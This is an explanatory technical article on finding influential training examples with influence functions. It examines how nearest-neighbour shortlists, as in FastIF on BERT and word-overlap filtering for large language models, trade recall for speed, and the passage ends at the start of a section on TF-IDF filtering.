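# Nearest-neighbour shortlists in the search for influential training examples

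## Influence search and why candidates are filtered first

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to individual examples in its training set. A typical question is which of several million documents made a language model more likely to give a particular answer. Researchers use the results to find mislabelled data, choose data for further training and investigate unsafe behaviour. The model output or test example under study is called the query, and the goal is to rank the training examples by their effect on it.

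The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on a query is to delete the example, retrain the model and see what changes. Doing this for every example in a large training set would take too much computation, so most methods estimate the change instead. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied one such estimate, the influence function from robust statistics, to neural networks. The influence function needs no retraining, but it does need a separate calculation for each training example, which is still too slow for millions of examples. A common solution is to use a fast similarity search to pick a shortlist of perhaps a few thousand candidates, then calculate influence only for those. The time saved is easy to measure, but it is hard to tell how many influential examples the shortlist misses, because the examples left out never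 get a score.

### The influence score

A neural network has a large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets them so as to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The gradient of the loss, written g, is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Koh and Liang's influence score joins the gradient of the query and the gradient of a training example into a single number:

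influence = −g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Both gradients are computed at the trained model's final parameters. The superscript T transposes the query's gradient so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It has p rows and p columns for a model with p parameters, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in any direction the parameters move. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

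The formula comes from supposing that one training example gets a small extra weight ε in the training objective and the parameters settle at the new minimum. To a first approximation, they move by −ε H⁻¹ g(example). This is a step downhill on the example's own loss, shorter in directions where the training loss curves steeply and longer where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by g(query) gives the resulting change in the query's loss. Deleting an example is equivalent to giving it an extra weight of −1/n, where n is the size of the training set, so the predicted effect of deletion is the score times −1/n.

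With the minus sign, a positive score means that more weight on the example would raise the loss on the query, so the example counts as harmful, while a negative score marks a helpful one. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) leaves the minus sign out because it describes the effect of removing an example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) measures the log-probability of the model's answer where Koh and Liang measure loss, so a helpful example's score is positive. Anyone comparing two published rankings therefore has to check first which sign convention each one uses.

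Some methods drop the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. This leaves −g(query) · g(example), the gradient dot product with a minus sign. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) weight each such product by the step size, sum them over several saved stages of training, and reverse the sign so that positive means helpful.

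Leaving out the curvature can change the ranking. Suppose a model has two parameters, the query has gradient (1, 1), and training examples A and B have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the sign, A's dot product with the query is 2 and B's is 1, so A ranks first. But if the loss curves steeply along the first parameter and gently along the second, H might be diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5. Dividing by the curvature then gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 2, which ranks B first.

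In real models the difference can be large. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well each method's scores predicted the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data. The dot product of compressed gradients reached 0.058. A method that stored gradients of the same size and added a curvature correction reached 0.312.

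### Why the cost grows with the training set

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ is too large to compute outright for a large network, because it has as many rows as the model has parameters. The usual method is to approximate the vector H⁻¹ g(query) once, store it, and take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. The dot products take little compute, but each of the n gradients requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, as in training.

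Grosse and colleagues, who studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, used a fast approximation for the query's side of the calculation, but computing the training gradients remained an obstacle. They point out that searching a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as the pretraining itself, which is millions of dollars, and that each new query would cost the same.

A training example's gradient is the same whatever the query, so queries can share the work of computing it. Grosse and colleagues collected queries, compressed the query vectors so that hundreds fitted in memory, and scored them all in a single pass over the data. The alternative is to compute every training gradient once and store it, but full gradients take up too much room. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *DATTRI-LLM* that a single example's gradient can have billions of entries. Even for GPT-2 small, gradients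 for 233,000 training examples at four bytes a number would take up about 116 terabytes. Systems that store gradients therefore compress them into short vectors.

In the *LoRIF* comparison, recomputing the training gradients for a batch of 487 queries took 20 hours, whereas reading compressed ones from storage and scoring them took 211 seconds. The compressed gradients filled 575 gibibytes, and the correlation with retrained models fell from 0.394 to 0.312. Building the store also requires one full gradient pass over the training data. For a language model that went through its data only a few times, that pass is a sizeable fraction of the training compute.

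A shortlist of k candidates needs k gradients per query instead of n, one for each training example. Whether this reduces the total computation depends on the number of queries. With 233,000 training examples and a shortlist of 10,000, about 23 queries need as many gradients as one pass over the whole training set. It takes somewhat more queries to reach that total if the shortlists overlap and the program stores the gradients it has computed. Shortlists therefore suit occasional queries against a very large corpus, such as investigating one odd answer, better than attribution in bulk.

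### The two-stage procedure

A search with a shortlist goes as follows.

1. Represent every training example, and the query, in a form that is cheap to compare. Usually this is an embedding, a vector that the model under study or a separate encoder produces for the example. It can also be a compressed gradient, or simply a record of which words occur.
2. Build an index over the representations of the training examples.
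3. Retrieve the k training examples that come closest to the query under some cheap similarity measure, the proxy.
4. Score those k. Compute H⁻¹ g(query), then each candidate's gradient, then the dot products.
5. Rank the candidates by score and return the top few.

Steps 1 and 2 run once per training set, and the remaining steps run for each query. An irrelevant candidate on the shortlist does little harm beyond the time it takes, because step 4 gives it a low score. But if step 3 misses an influential example, the later steps can't recover it.

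Recall is therefore the quantity to measure. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of this search on a text classifier in *FASTIF*. They define recall, R@m, as the share of the m most influential examples, found by scoring the full training set, that the shortlist contains. If the shortlist holds six of the top ten, R@10 is 60%.

A shortlist's recall means little until it is compared with chance. A random shortlist of k examples out of n contains any given influential example with probability k/n, so its expected recall is k/n, however many influential examples there are. For a shortlist of 4,000 out of 400,000, that is 1%. A proxy with 30% recall at that size does 30 times better than chance, though it still misses 70% of the influential examples. A recall of 60% is only slightly better than chance if the shortlist contains half the training set, because a random shortlist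 of that size has an expected recall of 50%.

R@m counts losing the most influential example the same as losing the hundredth. It also requires scoring every training example for at least a sample of queries, so it is hardest to obtain for the huge corpora where people most need a shortlist.

### Proxy error and index error

Proxy error occurs when the proxy ranks an influential example so low that even a perfect search would not return it. If the proxy ranks the example high enough but the search misses it because the search is approximate, the failure is an index error. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for similarity search in general. They write in *The Faiss library* that the accuracy of the whole system depends on how well the distance fits the task and, separately, on the quality of the approximate search.

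Suppose that 60% of the influential examples are among the query's k true nearest neighbours, and that the index returns 95% of those neighbours. If the index is no more likely to miss an influential neighbour than any other, the shortlist keeps about 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% of the influential examples.

Suppose a query has 100 influential examples, 60 of which are among its 1,000 true nearest neighbours, and the index misses 50 of those neighbours. Recall would drop to about 10% if all 50 were influential and stay at 60% if none were. If the index missed influential neighbours at the same rate as the others, recall would be 57%, and proxy error would account for 40 of the 43 points lost. Running an exact search for a sample of queries separates the two kinds of error. Influential examples that are still missing are proxy error, and the rest are index error. More search time reduces index error,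 while proxy error calls for a longer shortlist or a better proxy.

The influence formula compares gradients rather than how alike two examples look, so some proxy error is to be expected. Koh and Liang derived the score for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. The score includes something like the similarity of the two images, but it also includes H⁻¹ and a factor that grows with the training example's own loss, which gives outliers more weight. When they left H⁻¹ out, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model with a test image of a 7. With H⁻¹ restored, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful, which pixel similarity does not reveal.

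In the GPT-2 comparison, Li and colleagues also ranked training examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations alone. The correlation with retrained models was only 0.010. This is not encouraging for shortlists based on similarity, though a shortlist only has to include the influential examples somewhere in the top k, not put them in the right order.

### Exact and approximate search

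Exact search compares the query with every stored vector. It has no index error and is often the best choice for small collections. Douze and colleagues estimate that skipping some vectors becomes worthwhile at a collection size of around 10,000. Their library, Faiss (also written FAISS), is a Meta toolkit for this kind of search and has been open source since 2017. It offers exact search and a range of approximate indexes. Faiss stores, compresses and searches vectors that the user supplies, but it does not produce embeddings, so the choice of proxy and the resulting proxy error lie outside the library.

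An inverted file saves time by grouping the vectors into clusters, each with a centre. The search compares the query with the centres and then scans only the clusters whose centres are nearest. With one million vectors in 1,000 clusters of equal size, scanning ten clusters takes 1,000 comparisons with centres and 10,000 with vectors, for a total of 11,000 instead of one million. The search misses any near neighbour that lies just over the border in a cluster it doesn't scan. Scanning more clusters finds more of these neighbours but takes longer.

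Product quantisation reduces the memory needed to store embeddings. An embedding of 768 four-byte numbers takes up 3,072 bytes. The index splits it into 96 pieces of eight numbers and replaces each piece with the one-byte ID of the nearest of 256 typical patterns, learned beforehand for that position. The whole vector then takes 96 bytes, a thirty-second of the original. When a query comes in, the program calculates the squared distance from each piece of the query to each of the 256 patterns for that position and stores the results in a table. It can then estimate the squared distance to any stored vector by adding 96 table entries. Because these distances are approximate, vectors at nearly equal distances can change places, and a few will drop off the end of the shortlist.

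Many systems use both clustering and compression. The tumour-image search in *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) sorts its vectors into clusters, then compresses each vector's offset from its cluster centre to one byte for every sixteen numbers. Compressing the offset generally loses less information than compressing the vector itself.

A graph index links each vector to some of its near neighbours and to a few distant vectors. The search follows these links towards the query, keeping a list of promising vectors to try next, and it misses fewer near neighbours if it takes more steps. The best-known design is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). The links take up memory, and large graphs are slow to build. Douze and colleagues recommend graphs, typically for collections below a million vectors, and inverted files once the vectors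 no longer fit in memory without compression. Users of the library can define "near" as either a short distance or a large inner product.

Faiss has a similar two-stage search, in which a fast index picks a shortlist and a slower, more accurate comparison ranks it. Both stages estimate the same distance, so only index error can make the shortlist wrong. In influence search, however, the scoring step measures a different quantity from the proxy.

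### Ground truth and the retraining test

Measuring a shortlist's recall requires a reference set of influential examples. Guo and colleagues use the top of the ranking produced by scoring the full training set, which they call the "ground-truth" influential data-points. This is the right reference for measuring what the shortlist missed, but the full ranking is itself an estimate of how much each example influenced the model.

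The formula assumes that training reached a single best set of parameters, which rarely happens with large networks, and the methods only approximate the curvature. Koh and Liang compared their scores with real deletion and retraining and found a close match for logistic regression on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues found a weaker match for GPT-2 small. They trained it on a task with 1,024 examples and tested 50 deletions, one example at a time, over 50 paired training runs. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects averaged 0.40. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, got better agreement with retraining in almost every setting by computing the curvature term more accurately. So when a shortlist misses an example that the full ranking puts near the top, the full ranking may be wrong.

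Influence can also be defined in more than one way. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a linear classifier for pictures of clothing, a model simple enough for influence to be calculated accurately. They found that the ranking of examples depends on the behaviour measured (such as the loss on the query or the model's raw output), on whether an example is removed or reweighted, and on how training is assumed to respond. The ranking for a single gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking from the inverse Hessian. A proxy's recall against one of these rankings may therefore be a poor guide to its recall against the other.

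The stronger check is a retraining test, in which researchers remove the examples that a method selects, train the model again, and measure the change on the query. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) calls this the "gold standard". *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a typical version. The experimenters remove between 50 and 300 of the top-ranked blocks of training text, fine-tune GPT-2 again from the same starting point, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of blocks at random. They need the random control because removing any data changes the model a little.

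Removing a group also works better than removing one example, because the effect of a single deletion is tiny and easily lost in the randomness of training. Garima and colleagues point out that if the training set holds several near copies of an example, deleting one will probably change nothing, even though the copies together matter a good deal.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that retraining from scratch matches the definition of influence but calls it intractable in most practical settings. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 to get reference values for one of their experiments, which tested predictions for random halves of the data.

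A retraining test on the examples selected from a shortlist can show that they matter, but not whether the shortlist left out others that matter more. Testing for such omissions requires retraining once without the shortlist's top examples and once without the top examples from full scoring, then comparing how much the model's behaviour on the query changes in each case. If the two changes are about equal, the examples the shortlist missed were replaceable, even if its recall was low.

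## FastIF: neighbours in the model's own representation

FastIF was the first full test of a nearest-neighbour shortlist for influence scoring. Guo and colleagues, at Salesforce Research and the University of North Carolina, timed the search, compared the shortlist with complete influence rankings, and retrained the model without the examples the search found. They reported a speed-up of about 80 times, using a shortlist that contained at most about a fifth of the most influential examples. Removing the examples found this way still changed the model's loss about as much as removing those found by a full search.

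The model was BERT-base, a text model that Google released in 2018. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, a dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. To save computation, they froze the first nine layers, which left about 14.7 million trainable parameters. The influence scores cover only those parameters.

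To make the shortlist, FastIF uses Faiss to store the model's final representation of each training pair, the vector h that feeds the output layer. For a query, it returns the k training pairs whose vectors are closest to the query's in L2 (straight-line) distance. Guo and colleagues hypothesised that the most influential examples would be among these neighbours.

The vectors come from the fine-tuned model, and there is some evidence that this is better than using a general-purpose encoder. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on 10,000 MultiNLI sentence pairs and ranked 500 training examples for each of 100 test examples. Rankings by similarity in the fine-tuned model correlated modestly with rankings by influence. With Sentence-BERT, a general encoder not tuned on the task, the correlation was very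 small. This makes sense, since a general encoder may put two sentence pairs about trains close together even if one is a contradiction and the other is not.

### Where the time goes

Before FastIF can score any candidate, it needs the vector H⁻¹ g(query). It starts with u = g(query) and repeats the update

u ← g(query) + (I − H)u

where I is the identity matrix. Once u stops changing, the two sides are equal, so Hu = g(query) and u is the required vector. The program never builds H. At each step it estimates the product Hu from a small random batch of training examples. With the curvature scaled so that the process converges, this takes a thousand steps or more.

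This work happens once per query, however long the shortlist is. Guo and colleagues cut the computation by shrinking the batch, down to a single example if necessary, and averaged several independent runs to reduce the noise. These runs can go on separate graphics processors (GPUs).

The table gives the time per query in minutes. The first two rows are averages that Guo and colleagues measured over ten queries. The last two are linear extrapolations from those measurements.

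| Candidates scored | Original curvature estimate, one GPU | Faster estimate, one GPU | Faster estimate, four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.93 | 3.13 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 14.72 | 6.61 | 2.36 |
| 50,000 (extrapolated) | about 32 | about 22 | about 6 |
| All 393,000 (extrapolated) | about 176 | about 155 | about 41 |

In the first column, 9,000 extra candidates add 3.79 minutes, or about 0.025 seconds each. A thousand candidates therefore account for only 0.4 of the 10.93 minutes. The other 10.5 minutes or so don't depend on the number of candidates, and presumably nearly all of that time goes to the curvature estimate. At the same rate, a shortlist of 50,000 would take about 32 minutes, and the whole training set would take nearly three hours. This is consistent with the measured time of "more than 2 hours" for a search without a shortlist.

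A shorter shortlist can save only so much time, because part of the running time is fixed. Cutting the candidates from 10,000 to 1,000 removes 90% of the gradients but only about a quarter of the running time. With the original curvature estimate, the search would take ten and a half minutes even if the shortlist were empty.

The 80-fold speed-up is measured between two hours on one GPU and 1.46 minutes on four, so part of it comes from the extra hardware and the faster curvature estimate. With both, a full search would take about 41 minutes by extrapolation, and a shortlist of 1,000 would be about 28 times faster. The shortlist alone could not achieve even that speed-up, because the extra GPUs and the faster estimate are what cut the fixed running time to under a minute and a half.

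### How many influential examples the shortlist finds

To measure recall, Guo and colleagues scored the full training set for 100 test examples, half of which the model had classified correctly. They took the top 10, 100 and 1,000 examples from each full ranking and counted how many were in shortlists ranging from 10 to 100,000 examples. They did this separately for the most helpful examples, the most harmful, and the most influential regardless of sign.

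For influence regardless of sign, recall was close to 60% at k = 50,000 and about 20% at k = 5,000. Guo and colleagues put the recall of a random shortlist at around 15% and 1.5%. Dividing k by the size of the training set gives slightly less, about 13% and 1.3%. The neighbours therefore do nearly five times better than chance at the larger size and about sixteen times better at the smaller one. (The list of shortlist sizes they tested doesn't include 5,000, so the 20% may be a reading from the curve between 1,000 and 10,000.)

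Distance in the model's representation carries some information about influence. But a shortlist of 50,000 examples, an eighth of the training set, still misses about 40% of the top examples. Searching a shortlist of that size would take around 32 minutes with the original settings, about five and a half times faster than the extrapolated time for a full search.

The faster settings miss more of the influential examples. The 1,000 nearest neighbours are all among the 5,000 nearest, so a shortlist of 1,000 cannot have higher recall than one of 5,000. If the 20% figure is right, the shortlist of 1,000, which takes a minute and a half, misses at least 80% of the most influential examples.

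Almost all of this loss is probably proxy error. A modern GPU can compare a query with 393,000 vectors one by one in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use approximate search at this scale. Guo and colleagues don't break the loss down, but a better index is very unlikely to raise recall from 20% to anywhere near 100%.

Recall also differed between helpful and harmful examples. The shortlist tended to find more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful when the model had classified the query correctly, and more of the most helpful when it had not. Guo and colleagues suggest that the second result arises partly because misclassified queries tend to have a few very helpful training examples and many moderately harmful ones. The algebra of the output layer, set out below, predicts both results.

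### What the high correlations cover

Most of the evidence that FastIF loses little comes from a different experiment, in which Guo and colleagues compared its influence scores with those from the full method for 20 test examples. With a shortlist of 1,000, the Pearson correlation was 99.8% and the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, was 99.5%. Kendall's correlation, a stricter measure of rank agreement, was 96.9%. A shortlist of 10,000 gave about the same results. Guo and colleagues conclude that FastIF achieves reasonable quality with a fraction of the computation.

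FastIF produces scores only for the examples on the shortlist, so a correlation between the two sets of scores can cover only those examples. Both methods apply the same formula to them but approximate H⁻¹ g(query) differently. The comparison therefore tests the faster curvature estimate, which passes easily, but it cannot detect an influential example that the shortlist left out.

If FastIF had picked its 1,000 candidates at random, their scores would still agree almost perfectly with the full method's scores for the same candidates, although the shortlist would contain only about 0.25% of the most influential examples. If both methods had used the same curvature estimate, the correlation would have been exactly 100% for any shortlist.

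### What happened on retraining

The retraining test can reveal more about the shortlist, because each method selects its own examples to remove. Guo and colleagues took ten test examples, five the model had classified correctly and five it had misclassified. For each, they removed the 1, 5, 25, 50 or 100 most influential training examples, retrained the model, and measured the loss on the test example again. They did this with FastIF at shortlist sizes of 1,000 and 10,000, with the full method, and with random examples of each label as a control.

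Removing helpful examples generally raised the loss and removing harmful ones lowered it, as expected. FastIF's removals changed the loss about as much as the full method's, even though its shortlist missed most of the top-ranked examples. Both methods generally did better than random removal.

A shortlist can miss most of the top examples and still keep most of the predicted effect if influence is spread over many examples. Suppose the 100 most helpful examples in the full ranking have an average score of 1.0 (ignoring the sign), and the scores fall slowly, so that the 500th example still scores 0.8. A shortlist with 20% recall holds only 20 of the top 100. If it also holds 20% of the top 500, it contains 100 examples that each score at least 0.8. To a first approximation, the effect of removing a group is the sum of the individual effects. The full method's 100 examples add up to 100 and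 the shortlist's best 100 add up to at least 80, so the shortlist keeps at least four-fifths of the predicted effect.

Low recall is riskier when a few examples dominate. If one example scored 50 and the rest scored near 0.1, the result would depend almost entirely on whether the shortlist included that one. Misclassified queries seem closer to this case for helpful examples, where the shortlist's recall is also better.

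Some of the examples FastIF missed may also be ranked too high in the full ranking, which is only an estimate of the effect of removing each example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this effect itself depends heavily on the randomness of retraining.

The test is also small, with only ten queries, and 100 examples are about 0.025% of the training set. Guo and colleagues restricted the test to queries with at least 100 helpful or harmful examples. Nearly any query would meet that condition in a full ranking of all 393,000 examples, so they probably applied it to the shortlist, which would exclude some of the queries the shortlist served worst. They also didn't retrain at k = 50,000, so the 60% recall and the retraining results come from different shortlists.

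A more serious gap is that the control groups were all chosen at random. Nobody removed the nearest neighbours without scoring them first, so the test can't show how much the influence scores added to the similarity search. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran something close to this comparison, with their own BERT model and 50 test examples. They removed the top training examples under each method, retrained, and recorded the change in the probability of the label the model had originally predicted.

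| Examples removed | Random | Nearest by L2 distance | Highest influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, 50 of 10,000 | −0.039 | −0.102 | −0.042 |
| MultiNLI, 500 of 10,000 | −0.029 | −0.266 | −0.407 |
| Film-review sentiment, 50 of 6,920 | −0.028 | −0.028 | −0.054 |
| Film-review sentiment, 500 of 6,920 | −0.021 | −0.540 | −0.526 |

On MultiNLI, removing the 50 nearest neighbours had a clear effect, while removing the 50 examples with the highest influence scores did no better than removing 50 at random. With 500 removals, the influence scores did better than the nearest neighbours. On sentiment, the two methods were nearly equal at 500 removals, and at 50 neither was far from random, since the random result had a standard deviation of around 0.02. These influence scores used only the last layer, so they took less computation than FastIF's and were cruder. Still, the two rankings agreed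 only modestly, and removing the examples they picked had roughly comparable effects. A similar loss change in FastIF's retraining test is therefore weak evidence that FastIF found the same examples as the full search.

For some purposes, the shortlist doesn't need to include every influential example. Guo and colleagues also used FastIF to correct errors on HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that models get wrong when they rely on shared words. They took ten HANS examples, searched the MultiNLI training set for pairs that would help with them, and trained the model a little more on ten of those pairs, repeating this ten times. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5% on average, about 2.6% more than from training on the HANS examples directly. This only requires the shortlist to contain enough helpful pairs. Finding every mislabelled or planted example behind an error would require much higher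 recall.

### Similarity multiplied by error

The gradient of the output layer shows why a close neighbour can have little influence. Let h be the final representation of a training example, p the vector of probabilities that the model gives to the labels, and y a vector with a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The difference p − y is the prediction error. The output layer multiplies h by a weight matrix and turns the result into probabilities. For the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to that matrix is

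(p − y)hᵀ

which is a table with a row for each label and a column for each entry of h. Each cell holds one entry of the error times one entry of the representation. Let h′, p′ and y′ be the same quantities for the query. Multiplying the two tables cell by cell and adding up the results gives

(h · h′) × ((p − y) · (p′ − y′))

The first factor measures how similar the two representations are. The second measures whether the model makes errors in the same direction on both examples, and how large those errors are. Garima and colleagues derive the same split for any fully connected layer, to calculate the dot product without writing out the gradients. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) derives a version for the cosine of the angle between two gradients, which does not depend on their lengths. The paper uses this version to explain why, for a linear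 classifier, the training example with the highest cosine usually has the same label as the query.

The neighbour search uses only h, so it leaves out the second factor. If the model gives a query's three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first label is correct, the query's prediction error is (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1). We can compare two training examples with the same correct label.

- The first is close to the query, with h · h′ = 0.9. The model gives its correct label a probability of 0.99 and the second label 0.01, so its error is (−0.01, 0.01, 0). The product of the errors is about 0.01, and the score is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
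- The second is much further away, with h · h′ = 0.3. The model gives its correct label only 0.1 and the second label 0.9, so its error is (−0.9, 0.9, 0). The product of the errors is about 0.8, and the score is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The distant example has about 27 times as much influence by this measure, but a neighbour search would rank the nearer one first, and a short shortlist would omit the distant one. This should happen often in a well-trained classifier, because the model fits most of a query's neighbours well, so their gradients are tiny.

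The first factor has a smaller mismatch. The squared L2 distance between two vectors is ‖h‖² + ‖h′‖² − 2(h · h′), where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If all the representations had the same length, the nearest vectors would also have the largest dot products. In practice lengths vary, so a long vector can have a large dot product with the query without being close to it.

### Why helpful and harmful examples differ

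The second factor also explains why recall differs between helpful and harmful examples. Hanawa and colleagues point out that the product of the errors can be negative only if the two examples have different labels. When h · h′ is positive, training on one example improves the model's performance on the other if the product of the errors is positive, and worsens it if the product is negative.

Suppose a classifier has two labels, A and B, and the correct label for a query is A. Suppose also that a training example has the same representation as the query, so the model gives both the same probabilities.

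| Model's probability of A | Query classified correctly? | Training example's label | Product of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | A | 0.02 (helpful) |
| 0.9 | Yes | B | −0.18 (harmful) |
| 0.1 | No | A | 1.62 (helpful) |
| 0.1 | No | B | −0.18 (harmful) |

When the model correctly classifies the query as A, it probably already fits the neighbours labelled A, so they help very little. A neighbour labelled B lies where the model predicts A, so the model has a large error on it, and it does nine times as much harm as an A neighbour does good. The most helpful examples must then be the A examples that the model mistakes for B, which lie among the Bs, far from the query. A shortlist of neighbours therefore catches harmful examples more easily than helpful ones.

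The pattern reverses when the model misclassifies the query. An A query then lies among the Bs, along with the other A examples that the model gets wrong. These examples are close to the query, badly fitted and very helpful. The most harmful examples are Bs that the model misclassifies as As, and they are far from the query.

Most neighbours of a misclassified query should have a different label from the query and do a little harm, while a few share its label and help a lot. Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted the influence of 1,000 neighbours on each of 100 misclassified examples from a two-label version of MultiNLI. About 73% of the influences were harmful and 27% helpful, but the helpful ones were on average three times as strong as the harmful ones. For the HANS examples that depend on word overlap, only 5% were helpful, and these were about 25 times as strong.

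### Examples with large gradients

If an example's error is large enough, its score can be high for almost any query. Garima and colleagues saw this when they applied their method to a classifier of Wikipedia articles. Training examples that the model misclassified had high loss and large gradients, and appeared as strong influences on many different test examples, so the researchers filtered them out to get a clearer pattern. *RelatIF* (2020) describes this geometrically, treating influence as the length of a projection. A training example that moves the parameters a long way influences many queries, while one that moves them only slightly has to move them in the right direction to influence a query.

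Pezeshkpour and colleagues used each of their MultiNLI training examples as the query and checked whether a method would return that same example. L2 distance put it first every time, as it must unless there are duplicates. Influence scores from the last layer put it in the top ten only 0.01% of the time, because a few training examples with very large gradients took the top places for every query. When they normalised the gradients, so that only direction counted, the example came first in 92.5% of cases.

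Hanawa and colleagues found something similar across image, text and tabular data. On average, the nearest training example in the last hidden layer had the label the model predicted for the query 88% of the time, compared with 37% for the example with the highest influence score. So the two methods must have chosen different examples for at least half of the queries.

FastIF doesn't normalise its gradients, so its recall is measured against a ranking in which a few badly fitted examples can take the top places for many queries. A neighbour search will return these examples only for queries near them. If the same examples do keep appearing, a simple remedy is to add the training examples with the largest gradients to every shortlist. Finding them would take one gradient pass over the training set, or only a forward pass if the output layer's gradients are enough.

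Whether outliers are worth finding depends on the purpose. An outlier may have changed the model's behaviour on thousands of inputs, in which case leaving it out gives a false account of the training data. But it explains little about why the model gave one particular answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested HANS examples that their model got wrong because the premise and hypothesis shared many words. They expected a good method to return training pairs with the same feature. The overlap rate was 0.40 for random training pairs, 0.43 for the pair with the highest unnormalised influence score, and 0.56 for the nearest neighbour, so the similarity search found the cause of the error and the influence score mostly missed it. Normalising the gradients raised the rate for influence to 0.55.

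Some later work routinely normalises gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, scale them to unit length when testing influence methods on GPT-2 models, so that large gradients do not dominate. A neighbour shortlist would probably have higher recall against a normalised ranking, because gradient size would no longer affect the ranking, but FastIF's figures can't confirm this.

### Curvature and the other trained layers

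The product of similarity and error leaves out two parts of the full influence score, one of which is the inverse Hessian. K-FAC, a common approximation, splits a layer's curvature into one matrix for its inputs and another for its errors, so the score still separates into a similarity factor and an error factor. The similarity factor becomes hᵀA⁻¹h′, where A describes how the representations vary over the training set. A⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which they vary most, but L2 distance depends mainly on those directions. Including curvature can therefore make nearness to a query a worse guide to influence on it.

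The Hessian may not have mattered much in this case, since Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence scores with and without it ranked training examples in a similar order for their BERT models. But a curvature correction made a large difference in Li and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, so the result may not carry over from classifiers to language models.

The rest of the network is also missing. BERT-base has 768 entries in its final representation, so an output layer for three labels has only about 2,300 weights out of FastIF's 14.7 million trainable parameters. Each weight matrix in the lower layers has a gradient of the same form, with that layer's input in place of h and an error signal passed back from the output in place of p − y. These layers are applied to every word piece, so the dot product becomes a sum over pairs of word pieces, one from each example. The full score adds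 up the dot products from all the layers. A training example could be far from the query in the final representation and still resemble it in a lower layer.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the output-layer product to estimate how training on one token affects another in a language model. It drops a second term, which involves the output weights and takes much more computation, on the hypothesis that the hidden representations hold enough information about similarity. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found some support for this kind of shortcut in BERT classifiers, where influence scores from the top five layers correlated highly with scores from the last layer alone.

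Researchers still disagree about which layers give the best scores. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that later layers exaggerate influence. Different examples push the same weights in opposite directions, so their gradients can be large but largely cancel out, and the weights hardly move. The paper proposes using the word-embedding layer at the bottom of the network instead. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that this cancellation is an unreliable guide to how good a layer's scores are, and proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve the influence estimate.

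If the last layer does track the full score in a model like FastIF's, ranking by the output-layer product would be a better way to make the shortlist. The product needs only h, p and y, which come from a forward pass and can be stored for every training example. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that last-layer influence took less than 0.01 seconds per query on the sentiment data, compared with about five minutes for the top five layers. The shortlist would also include the distant, badly fitted examples that L2 distance leaves out. Guo and colleagues tested only distance, so how much recall this would add is unknown.

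## Word-overlap filtering of a language model's pretraining data

FastIF searched 393,000 sentence pairs. A large language model's pretraining corpus is far bigger, and each gradient takes more computation because the model is bigger too. Grosse and colleagues first made their shortlists for *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* by looking for passages that shared words with the query. They found that this filter hid some of the effects they most wanted to study, so they switched to unfiltered scans of part of the corpus.

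The experiments used four language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Each training example was a passage of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and each query was a prompt with a completion. The influence score estimates how much an extra copy of the passage in the training data would raise the log-probability of the completion. It covers only the weights in the MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's parameters.

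### Why a full search costs as much as pretraining

Grosse and colleagues computed H⁻¹ g(query) with EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation, instead of FastIF's repeated updates. They fit it once per model, and each query then needs only matrix multiplications. In their tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the repeated updates and at least ten times faster.

The gradients of the training passages must still be computed. Each one takes a forward and a backward pass, as in pretraining, so scoring a corpus that the model saw about once takes about as much compute as training on it did. The gradients from pretraining can't be reused because they belong to earlier versions of the weights. Some methods need only the forward pass, which makes them about three times faster, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one.

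### The TF-IDF filter

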